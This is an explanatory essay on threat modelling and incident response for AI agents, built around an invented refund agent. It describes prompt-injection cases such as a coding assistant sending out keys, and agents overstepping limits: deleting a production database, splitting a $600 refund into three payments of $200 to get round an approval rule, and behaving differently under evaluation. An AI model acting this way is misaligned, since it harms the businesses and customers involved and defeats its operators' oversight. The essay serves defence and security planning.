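# Threat modelling before launch and incident response after it: when to use each for AI agents

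## What the two practices are and what AI agents change

Organisations use threat modelling and incident response to limit the harm their software can do. Both practices come from computer security. In threat modelling, a team works out before launch what could go wrong with a system and changes the design accordingly. In incident response, people detect, stop and repair what goes wrong once the system is in use. Organisations now apply both to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps and act through tools such as email, databases or code. The harness is the software around the model that provides its tools, memory, instructions and permissions.

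A team about to launch an agent usually has less time than it would like. What should it do beforehand, and what should it prepare for afterwards? One answer comes from Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that helps customers through security incidents. In slides for the US standards body NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Saul (2026) recommended four jobs for anyone running an AI system:

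- list every account, key and role that the system can use;
- map where its data comes from and where it goes;
- write down how it fails, including failures that look like normal behaviour;
- draw up one decision tree for containment, which means stopping an incident from doing further harm before anyone knows or repairs the cause.

Saul specialises in incident response, but a threat modeller would also ask for the first three items on his list. He wants all four finished before anything goes wrong, and says the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring".

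### Threat modelling

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about its security and privacy. A representation is usually a diagram of the system's parts and the data that passes between them. The result is a threat model, a written account of what the system is, what could go wrong, what the team does about it and what risk remains.

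The best-known threat modelling method consists of four questions. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out their wording between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he explains what each question is for.

1. *What are we working on?* The team sketches the system, or the part of it that it is changing, until everyone has the same picture.
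2. *What can go wrong?* The team looks for ways in which the system could cause or suffer harm. Some teams use a checklist such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for common kinds of threat, but the question works without one.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* For each problem the team can reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. The risk left after the chosen measures is the residual risk, and a named person should accept it.
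4. *Did we do a good job?* Shostack means both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. The Manifesto's version lowers the bar a little and asks about a "good enough" job.

People often turn the first question into "What are we building?" Shostack objects because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including parts that it finished long ago and can no longer change easily. He knows that a narrow view can miss threats that appear only in the whole system, which worries some security people, but he replies that the wider the view, the less of the analysis a team can act on. With agents, that worry deserves more weight than he gives it. A tool for reading email and a tool for paying customers each do little harm alone, but an agent with both can pay out money while reading text that any stranger can email to it.

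Threat modelling is older than the four questions. Shostack traces it to Microsoft, where Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote *The threats to our products* in 1999. His own questions first appeared in their modern form in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. Because the practice began in security, people who use it tend to look for attackers. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from his firm Shostack + Associates, describes what can go wrong as the effect of "malicious actors successfully attacking" a system. The second question also covers the many failures that involve no malice, but a team with this habit may look only for attackers.

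### Incident response

An incident is an event in which a system is compromised, fails or acts outside its permitted scope, so that someone must intervene. The need to intervene separates an incident from an ordinary glitch. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used a similar threshold in an exercise with more than 50 AI experts. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise covered security incidents serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require intervention.

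NIST has issued guidance on handling incidents since 1991. Many teams take their vocabulary from Revision 2 of its Special Publication 800-61, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), which divides the work into four phases. In preparation, the organisation staffs and trains a response team, gets its tools ready and secures its systems so that fewer incidents happen. In detection and analysis, the team spots the signs of an incident, finds out what happened, ranks its urgency and notifies the right people. In containment, eradication and recovery, the team limits the harm, gathers evidence, removes the cause and restores service. In post-incident activity, the team reviews the incident to draw lessons and decides which evidence to keep. NIST followed it with Revision 3 in 2025. According to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI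 cybersecurity incidents*, this revision treats response as an integral part of an organisation's security strategy.

Cichonski and colleagues say a response capability is needed because preventive work lowers the number of incidents, but some happen anyway. Incident response happens after launch, but much of the work that makes it possible belongs to their first phase and happens before launch. Someone has to write the runbook, which sets out the steps, roles and decisions for handling one kind of incident, while there is still time to think. A hurried team therefore has to choose between spending time on a runbook and spending it on a threat model.

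Red teaming and monitoring are easy to confuse with threat modelling and incident response. In red teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. In slides for NIST, In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes the AI version as a "time-bound evaluation of risks" (In-Q-Tel, 2026). A threat model, by contrast, can start from a sketch and last as long as the system does. Monitoring means continuously collecting and checking records from a running system. It warns responders of problems but can't stop anything unless someone has connected it to a switch that can.

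### What an agent changes

Neither practice was designed with language models in mind. In NIST's (2026) programme for a workshop in May, Saul calls the four-phase cycle proven but argues that each phase needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent. Four properties of agents explain why.

Engineers write an AI agent's instructions and supply its tools, but the model produces the sequence of steps as it runs, based on the text it has read so far. Engineers therefore can't work out what an agent will do by reading its code, as they can, at least in principle, with ordinary software. Some of the text an agent reads comes from outsiders. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, points out that language models do not separate instructions from other data, as reported in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). A sentence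 in a customer's email can therefore affect the agent in the same way as a sentence from its operator.

The same input can also lead an agent to take different actions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the NIST workshop saw this as a problem for investigators, who may be unable to reproduce an incident. Testers can also miss a rare fault. Suppose an agent goes wrong in one run out of 200, with each run independent. A team that tries it 20 times before launch has about a 90% chance (0.995^20) of seeing no fault. At 1,000 runs a day, the same agent will go wrong about five times a day.

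An agent also acts with real credentials, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens that let it into other systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga describes an agent as "an identity with credentials". NIST warned in August 2026 against lending agents the logins of human users, the Japanese trade site @IT reported in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. If an employee lends an agent a login, the records no longer show clearly who did what. The employee's permissions are also often wider than the agent's task needs. An agent can work across several tools in a short time, delete data or code, and find stray credentials that give it still more access. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Wide access also makes an agent harder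 to contain. ExecutiveGov reported that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it reaches several connected services, and that responders may have to revoke its credentials.

Finally, an agent can do damage without an attacker. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent doing a routine task for PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials and responded by deleting an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. This is one party's account of its own failure, and others might put the blame elsewhere, but if it is right, the agent did the damage with permissions it already had.

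A defence designed for intruders has little to offer in such a case. NIST acknowledged this in its report on the workshop. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The warning is based on discussions among more than 400 participants in May, not on measurements of how often the old cycle fails. Detecting, containing and reviewing still make sense for a misbehaving agent, but it is hard to know what to look for and what to switch off.

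### Three kinds of agent incident

It helps to ask where the harmful action came from. There are three possibilities.

The first is an attack, in which someone outside manipulates the agent or the systems it depends on. A common method is prompt injection, where the agent reads text in an email, web page or file and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant read a documentation page containing hidden instructions, then sent code and access-key data to an outside address. That address was on the assistant's default list of permitted addresses, so the list did not block the transfer.

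A malfunction can happen without an adversary. The agent tries to do its assigned task but gets it wrong, perhaps because it misreads a document, makes up a fact or receives bad data from a tool. The PocketOS incident is harder to classify. Deleting a database was not part of the routine task, so one could call it a gross malfunction or put it under the remaining heading.

That heading, departure from instructions, covers cases where the agent takes significant steps that nobody asked for and that breach the limits on its task. For instance, an agent might get around a restriction because it keeps the agent from finishing the job.

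NIST has moved towards this separation during 2026. In May, *AI Incident Management*, by two NIST staff members (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed only two categories. The first covers attacks on AI, including prompt injection and model theft. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, and includes both invented facts and "reward hacking", in which a system achieves a high score by means its designers did not want. MeriTalk later reported that NIST planned to cover cybersecurity incidents in one part of its revised guidance and possibly misuse and malfunction in a second, with a separate document for highly capable agents that act outside their task during training and evaluation.

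### Control incidents and near misses

NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly published that separate document, a set of ten voluntary practices, on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI because of a recent executive order on official language. The agencies also coined two terms, and National Law Review reported their definitions.

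An "SI control incident", or control incident, occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures, explicit or implicit, that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

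In the first definition, "significant" excludes odd but harmless steps, and "implicit" means that an operator need not have written down every prohibition in advance. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies therefore exclude cases where an agent obeys a prompt injection, since it was instructed, though by the wrong person. They also exclude cases where someone has deliberately planted a backdoor in the model.

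The exclusion exists because in a conventional cybersecurity incident the system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. But a control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and messages to outsiders.

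The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA singled out agents that have reduced safeguards and are not yet publicly released. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers", the organisations that put an agent to use, as distinct from the developers that make the underlying model. The definitions therefore give an ordinary company with a customer-service agent useful vocabulary but create no duty for it.

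In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that may end up as victims. A specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, made a more practical objection in a sponsored article, summarised in Arabic in Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. After an incident, investigators usually have an account, its permissions and a record of actions, but do not know why the agent acted as it did. Both critics work for companies with a commercial interest in the issue, but the practical objection is sound. Whether an injected instruction caused a payment matters for the repair and for any report to the authorities, but it matters little to the person who has to stop the next payment. That person can act on what the agent is doing long before anyone has established the cause.

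### An invented example: the refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The refund agent reads customer emails, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $200 without approval.

| Kind of incident | What the invented refund agent does | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | It reads an email with a hidden instruction to refund an order that never existed, and pays | No, because an adversary supplied the instruction |
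| Malfunction | It misreads the returns policy and refunds orders that do not qualify | Doubtful: it is attempting its assigned task, but it breaks the shop's policy |
| Departure from instructions | Faced with a $600 claim that needs approval, it makes three payments of $200 without being told to | Yes, if the shop regards the breach as significant |

The agencies' definition is hard to apply to the middle row, which could be argued either way. The shop instructed the agent to pay refunds, but not these refunds, and "pay only what is due" is surely an implicit policy. The bottom row is clearer because the three payments together defeat the purpose of the $200 limit, even though each is within it.

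If a fault makes the refund agent pay 60 wrong refunds an hour, averaging $50 each, the shop loses $3,000 an hour. No single refund looks alarming or exceeds the $200 the agent may pay without approval. That limit doesn't cap the number of refunds, so the total loss depends on how long the fault runs before someone notices and stops it.

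## The case for threat modelling before launch, and what a threat model should contain

The invented refund agent can lose $3,000 an hour because, before launch, its designers let it pay refunds without approval and set no limit on how many. People who put design first want a team to find such decisions while it can still change them easily. Shostack calls threat modelling the "measure twice, cut once" of cybersecurity. He points out that other programs soon come to depend on a piece of software, so a late change in one place forces changes elsewhere, and a team that finds a risk late has fewer ways to deal with it.

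Six government agencies give similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to do threat modelling when planning a deployment. They also ask for tested incident response procedures, so they do not treat early design work as a replacement for incident response.

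### Why limit an agent before it runs

An agent cannot misuse access it does not have. The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the identity of a trusted agent. In a second scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write to the whole file system. An insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

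These scenarios are illustrations, not case reports, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because narrow permissions limit the damage whether or not anyone notices the attack. But agents sometimes find stray credentials, so a team has to look for everything the agent could reach, not only what the team meant to give it.

Limits matter more when an agent reads text from outsiders, because nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions hidden in that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data. Language models have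 no equivalent defence, because they do not separate instructions from data.

Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for signs of an attack. David C expects these methods to make attacks harder, but not to end them. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) gives an example that contains no command. An employee's expense claim for a stay at the Ritz includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' out-of-policy expenses than to lose their loyalty. Shostack expects the claim to be approved if a language model processes it and nothing else checks it.

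Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", while David C says it may never be fully fixed. Either way, a team preparing to launch has to assume that some injections will succeed. David C advises considering the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which keep working when an injection succeeds. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text.

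Applied strictly, that rule would stop the hypothetical refund agent from paying anyone. Strangers who email the shop aren't allowed to issue refunds, so an agent that reads their emails couldn't issue them either. The shop could instead have the agent fill in a form and let ordinary code decide whether to pay. Code can check that an order exists and that the parcel came back, but it can't tell whether a lamp arrived broken, and the shop presumably wanted a language model for judgements like that. According to a paper on agent security quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, hard restrictions can make a versatile agent much less useful, but a model's own judgement is too easy to manipulate. Limits therefore reduce the damage an injection can do, but an agent that is still useful usually carries some of the risk.

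Responders also can't undo some actions. A shop may be able to recover a wrong refund, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and sending data out of the network. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is a good argument for a checkpoint before irreversible actions, but a weaker one for analysing everything in advance, because a quick repair may work just as well when the harm can be undone.

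The customers whose orders the refund agent can read did not consent to its use, and they will bear part of the harm if it fails. The agencies therefore want written policies that define legal accountability and risk ownership. A manager who has to sign for a stated loss before launch has a reason to ask how likely it is, and can refuse. David C treats refusal as a proper outcome, because a task may not suit a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The signature helps customers only if the person who signs also answers for harm to them, not just for the shop's losses.

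### Describing the system

Shostack's four questions don't prescribe a format for a threat model. For an AI agent, ten items answer them. Purpose and scope, assets, a diagram, the parties and the design assumptions describe what the team is working on. Threats and their ratings describe what can go wrong. Measures and residual risk record what the team will do about it, and tests show whether the team did a good job.

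A few sentences are enough to state the agent's purpose and scope, including what it must not do. For the invented refund agent, they might read: "The agent answers refund requests by email and pays refunds of up to $200 without approval. It pays only what the returns policy allows. It does not change orders, prices or customer accounts. This document covers the agent, its harness and its three tools (order lookup, payment and email), but not the payment company's own systems." The second sentence is worth including even though it looks obvious, because without it people can argue after an incident about whether a refund outside the policy broke a rule or was merely a mistake.

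The assets are whatever the shop would mind losing or exposing, such as money, customer data, the key that authorises payments and the logs that show who did what. The agent's instructions and memory are also assets, though teams easily overlook them. Anyone who can change either can change what the agent does. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that stores its conversations in long-term memory, so a single successful injection can influence every later conversation.

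The diagram shows the system's parts as boxes and the data passing between them as arrows. The team then draws a line across each trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parts that should not trust each other equally. The refund agent has boundaries where customer emails come in and where it looks up orders, requests a payment and sends a reply. Another lies between the shop's staff and the harness, since staff can change the agent's instructions. People tend to leave the boundaries out. Shostack recalls a student on one of his courses who called a language model's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

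A threat model should put a boundary between the model and its tools, even when the same company runs both. Once the model has read a stranger's email, its requests to the tools may reflect what the stranger wants. Leath and Huang report that in the vast majority of the agent codebases they scanned, text passed from the user through the model to the tools with practically no checks. They attribute this to the frameworks developers use to build agents, which make it easy to connect a tool but don't provide checks between the model and the tool by default.

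The threat model should next list the parties who could cause harm. For the refund agent, these include dishonest customers, outside attackers, careless or dishonest staff, and suppliers such as the model's developer and the payment company. The agent itself also belongs on the list because, whatever it intends, it may reach its goal by a route that its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. They add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to take the agent off the list.

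The last part of the description is the design assumptions, the statements that the design relies on for safety, such as "This agent cannot reach the internet." The refund agent's designers might assume that every refund goes through the payment service, that the agent cannot change its own limits and that nobody else uses its payment key. A team should write these down because a false assumption can defeat a measure that otherwise works. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the stored answer afterwards. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions, and later reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The designers had assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the permissions checked at start-up would remain correct.

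### Listing the threats

To list threats, the team works through the diagram with a checklist of threat types. At each part and each arrow that crosses a trust boundary, it considers how each type could occur. Most teams use STRIDE, named for the initials of its six categories. The last row of this table shows a seventh, which the ASTRIDE method adds for agents.

| Category | Meaning | Example with the invented refund agent |
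|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief writes from an address that looks like a customer's |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone edits the returns policy that the agent reads |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The agent shares a staff login, so nobody can prove who paid a refund |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | The agent emails one customer's address to another |
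| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of bogus claims keeps honest customers waiting |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A customer gets the agent to change a setting that only staff may change |
| AI agent-specific attacks (ASTRIDE) | Manipulating an agent's instructions, memory, reasoning or use of tools | A hidden line in an email leads the agent to refund an order that never existed |

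*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) lists four threats under the seventh heading: prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in the agent's memory or working text), unsafe use of tools and subversion of the model's reasoning. It also describes software that reads a system diagram and proposes threats. The software uses three image-reading models, trained on about 1,200 synthetic examples, and a fourth model that merges their answers. In a sample diagram, one of the three models found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools afterwards. The evaluation consists of sample outputs like this one and training curves, and gives no rate of missed threats. The curves suggest that the model partly memorised its training examples.

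The extra category is useful even to a team that doesn't use the software. An experienced modeller could classify prompt injection as tampering or elevation of privilege, but STRIDE's six headings wouldn't lead a beginner to look for it.

Huang (2025), writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE is a good starting point but leaves out poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions by agents and the effects of agents on one another. His own method, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), starts from the system's architecture instead of from types of threat. The team divides the agent and its surroundings into seven layers, lists the threats in each, and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. The descriptions below follow Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building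 A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*.

| MAESTRO layer | What it contains | Example with the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | A customer alters a photo so that the model sees damage that isn't there |
| 2. Data operations | The data that the agent uses, and how the system stores and processes it | False entries in the order database make unpaid orders look paid |
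| 3. Agent frameworks | The software for building and connecting agents | A compromised add-on changes the refund amount before it reaches the payment service |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, networks and containers | An intruder on the server copies the payment key |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tools for testing and monitoring the agent | An attacker deletes wrong refunds from the monitoring data |
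| 6. Security and compliance | Security controls across all the other layers | A fraudster learns to write claims that the shop's AI fraud checker passes |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents and the places where they interact | A fake courier agent confirms the return of a parcel that nobody sent |

In Huang's example of an attack across layers, the attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure to reach a running agent, then plants false data in the agent's data store. That data corrupts the model when its developers next use it for an update. A team that examined each part separately could rate every step as moderate and miss how the steps combine.

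Habler and colleagues applied the seven layers to systems in which agents send each other tasks. One threat they found was task replay, in which an attacker captures a valid request and sends it again, so that the receiving agent repeats the task. A refund agent, for example, would pay the same refund twice. This can also happen without an attacker, if the payment service is slow to respond and the harness repeats the request.

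Every method has gaps. STRIDE is strong on ordinary computer security, including dull but damaging problems such as shared logins, but has nothing specific to the model. ASTRIDE adds attacks on the model, though a team can go through all seven of its headings and still overlook an honest mistake. MAESTRO covers other agents, suppliers and the monitoring tools themselves, but it takes the most work. In a comparison of methods, Shostack rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as very high, though he has a rival method to promote and did not evaluate how many distinctive threats MAESTRO covers.

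His rival method, PHANTOM-B, lists eight problems to consider in the parts of a system that contain a language model. It is meant to be used alongside STRIDE, which covers the whole system. The list includes prompt injection, training problems, bias and missing security engineering. It also includes problems that can arise without an attacker: the model makes something up, nobody can explain its output, people treat it as a thinking being, or they rely on it too much. For the refund agent, the team would consider what happens if the model makes up a returns rule, or if staff stop checking its work because it is usually right.

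A $600 claim that the agent pays in three parts of $200 is hard to place in any of these frameworks. It fits loosely under elevation of privilege and under ASTRIDE's unsafe use of tools. MAESTRO lists tool misuse as a threat, but Huang defines it as the result of manipulation, and nobody manipulated the agent here. PHANTOM-B comes closest, with a prompt about which decisions the model makes and what it controls. A team is more likely to find this threat by starting from the $200 limit and working out how an agent could stay within it and still defeat its purpose.

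Shostack says he intends his list as prompts, not categories. A team can treat the other lists the same way, because it doesn't matter where a threat belongs once someone has thought of it. A small team with a single agent would do well to use STRIDE at every boundary and PHANTOM-B at the model, then check MAESTRO's seven layers for parts of the system it has forgotten. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a similarly limited use of MAESTRO, to answer "What are we working on?" The full MAESTRO method makes more sense for an organisation whose agents deal with other agents. These recommendations are judgements about what each list covers, and aren't based on counts of the threats teams find with it.

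### Rating the threats and choosing measures

A team soon lists more threats than it has time to address, so it has to rate them. Huang rates each threat by likelihood and impact. For an agent, it helps to estimate the likelihood per task and multiply it by the number of tasks. Suppose the invented refund agent handles 100 requests a day and misjudges one in 200. It will pay a wrong refund about every other day, and at $50 each the shop loses $25 a day. A fault that produces 60 wrong refunds an hour is far less likely, but it costs as much in one minute as the occasional misjudgements cost in two days. Before launch, these figures are mostly guesses, useful for ranking threats but little else. Money is only part of the impact. Sending a customer's address to a stranger costs the shop nothing on the day, but it deserves a high rating because nobody can reverse it.

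The best measure is often to remove something the system doesn't need. The refund agent doesn't need to choose where the money goes, since the payment service can always return it to the card that paid for the order. Removing that choice defeats most schemes for stealing from the shop, however persuasive the email. Shostack gives a similar example from ordinary software, in which a team decides not to collect pictures of identity documents because it would have to protect them and would never use them again. He says one result of threat modelling is knowing what the team will not do and why, and he thinks developers are more likely to keep this in mind later if they did the analysis themselves.

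Organisations that must convince an auditor can start from published lists of threats. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking common software weaknesses, has published a list for AI agents. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that OWASP's generative AI project published a table in May 2026 linking this list to AIUC-1, an externally audited security standard for AI agents. A team can use the table to trace a threat to a requirement. The table also exposed eight gaps in the standard, so passing the audit does not show that a team has dealt with every threat on OWASP's list.

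A threat model for the invented refund agent might include the six threats and measures below. The payment service is ordinary software between the agent and the shop's money.

| Threat | Boundary crossed | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to refund an order that never existed | Customer email to agent | The payment service checks that the order exists and pays only to the original card | A real customer can talk the agent into an undeserved refund of up to $200 |
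| The agent misreads the returns policy and refunds orders that do not qualify | Agent to payment service | Ordinary code checks the purchase date, and a cap holds total refunds to $500 an hour | Claims that need judgement can still go wrong, at up to $500 an hour |
| The agent pays a $600 claim in three parts of $200 | Agent to payment service | The payment service adds up all refunds on an order and requires approval above $200 | A customer with several orders can receive up to $200 on each, within the hourly cap |
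| The harness repeats a request, or an attacker replays it, and the shop pays twice | Harness to payment service | Each claim has a unique number, and the service rejects a number it has already paid | Two emails about one return may get different numbers |
| The agent sends one customer's order details to another | Order database to agent, then agent to outgoing email | The lookup tool returns only orders from the sender's verified account | Anyone who controls a customer's mailbox can see that customer's orders |
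| A thief copies the agent's payment key | Server to payment service | The key allows only refunds, expires after an hour and falls under the hourly cap | The thief can trigger up to $500 in false refunds before the key expires |

Each of these measures is ordinary software that the agent cannot alter, as David C recommends, so none depends on the model's resistance to manipulation. If the designers had put the $500 cap in the agent's instructions, someone could have persuaded the agent by email to exceed it.

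To enforce the cap, the payment service should count refunds over the last 60 minutes and hold any that would take the total above $500. If it started a new count on the hour instead, a fault could pay $500 at 10:59 and another $500 at 11:00. Refunds normally total about $200 an hour, so customers won't notice the cap. After a holiday they might, because honest claims could exceed $500 an hour and the excess would have to wait for a member of staff. The cap also creates a new threat, because someone who gets a few false claims through can use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting. Since a measure can add a threat, the team has to go through the list of threats again after choosing its measures.

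### Residual risk and tests

The last column of the table is the residual risk, and someone with the authority to accept that risk should sign it. An entry such as "some fraud possible" is too vague for that person to assess, but the cap makes it possible to state a maximum loss. Suppose the fault that pays 60 wrong refunds an hour starts at 6 p.m. and the invented shop's staff notice it at 8 a.m. Over those 14 hours, the shop would lose $42,000 without the cap and at most $7,000 with it.

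The shop's finance director can accept $7,000 a night, or refuse and ask for a lower cap after closing time, which would make more customers wait until morning. The director can also ask for someone to be on call. The entry should include the director's name, the date and the conditions under which the acceptance holds, such as the current cap and set of tools. Otherwise, an acceptance signed when the agent had three tools may be applied after it has ten.

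The team still has to show that its measures work. Shostack's question about whether the team did a good job began as a fairly mechanical check that it had a diagram, had found threats, had filed tickets for them and had fixed the problems. For an agent, the check should include trying to break each measure. A tester can bypass the agent and send the payment service a request for $201, a claim number it has already paid, or somebody else's order. An easily forgotten test is to send two $100 requests at the same moment when $400 has already been paid in the last hour. Each request fits under the cap by itself, but a carelessly written program will approve both.

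Tests like these are more conclusive than tests of the agent's behaviour, because a rule in ordinary code normally gives the same answer every time. A handful of tests can settle whether the rule works, while trials of the agent can easily miss a rare fault. The team should still test the agent, and ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest taking the scenarios from the threat model, including unusual cases, and varying the tools and the degree of autonomy. These trials help estimate how often the measures will be needed, but they can't replace them.

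### When the boundaries move

Leath and Huang favour threat modelling, but they raise a serious objection to all this. The traditional method assumes that trust boundaries stay fixed, whereas an agent's model picks its actions as it runs. After a single message, it might read a file, run a command, query a database and send the result to an outside address, crossing a different boundary at each step. The user's text can influence which boundaries it crosses. The agent also keeps changing as developers add tools and rewrite its instructions, so the threat model in the company wiki no longer describes the current agent.

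The objection about run time is only half right. The model determines which boundaries the agent crosses, but the agent's tools and credentials limit which ones it can cross. Nobody can predict in what order the refund agent will use its three tools, yet anyone can list what those tools allow. A threat model that describes what the agent can do, rather than what it is expected to do, therefore holds for every run unless the agent can gain new access. The agencies warn of agents that load new software packages as they work or create sub-agents, and an agent with a command line may find credentials that nobody knew about. The objection is therefore weak for an agent with a few narrow tools but strong for a general-purpose agent with a command line. Dandy, who works for Shostack's firm, sees unpredictable systems with fuzzy boundaries as a reason to do threat modelling. She is right, but a team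 can't finish it before launch if the agent can gain new access later.

The complaint that threat models go stale is harder to dismiss. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Over time, other agents came to rely on its output and trust its actions, which made it a more valuable target even though nobody had changed it.

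In work published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Leath and Huang propose keeping the threat model with the code and checking it in the build pipeline, which automatically tests each change before it joins the product. They built an open-source tool called TITO that scans an agent's code, identifies its parts and data flows, and lists threats by MAESTRO layer. On a sample agent with five tools, a scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. TITO linked several of the threats into one path from a user's message through the model to a command line, with no permission check along the way. A team can set TITO to run on every proposed change and block those that introduce a critical threat. It can also compare the threats before and after a change, so that a developer who adds a tool sees only the risks that come with it.

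This works well when a developer adds a tool to an existing agent. Leath and Huang say that teams which see these comparisons start adding checks and permissions voluntarily, but they made the tool that produces the comparisons and give no figures. They also report that every agent with access to tools has critical threats. A rule that blocks all critical threats would therefore block every such agent, so in practice a team has to accept the existing threats and block only new ones. The comparison then leaves out the threats that were there from the start, which may be the worst.

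Many changes also happen outside the code. According to Leath and Huang, scanning code covers MAESTRO's first three layers, and the other four need information from the running system. If someone at the invented shop raises the $500 cap on the payment company's website, the code stays the same, so no scan runs. The same is true when the model's developer releases a new version under the old name, or when another company's agent starts to rely on the refund agent's answers. Leath and Huang plan to add a feature to TITO that warns a team when its threat model is out of date. Until then, people have to notice such changes and reopen the threat model themselves.

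TITO's scan of one moderately complex agent produced 204 recommendations. TITO ranks them by the number of threats each would address, but someone still has to choose which to carry out before launch, and a named person has to accept the remaining risks.

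## The case for preparing to respond, and what a runbook should contain

Even a team that carries out all of those recommendations will have gaps in its list of threats, because people can list only the threats they think of or that someone has already seen elsewhere. Those who put response first would therefore spend more of the time before launch preparing to notice and stop harm. One response can also deal with many causes. If the invented shop revokes the refund agent's payment key, the payments stop, whether a hidden instruction, a misread policy or a repeated request set them off. The $500 hourly cap also limits losses from a range of causes, but it only slows the loss, and someone still has to end it.

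Real use also reveals rare faults that tests miss, and heavier use reveals them sooner. If a fault occurs in one run out of 10,000, a developer whose model handles a million runs a day should see it about 100 times on the first day. The invented shop, with 100 requests a day, should expect it about once in 100 days. A small company therefore learns far less from its own use than a large developer does, and has to rely mostly on what others find.

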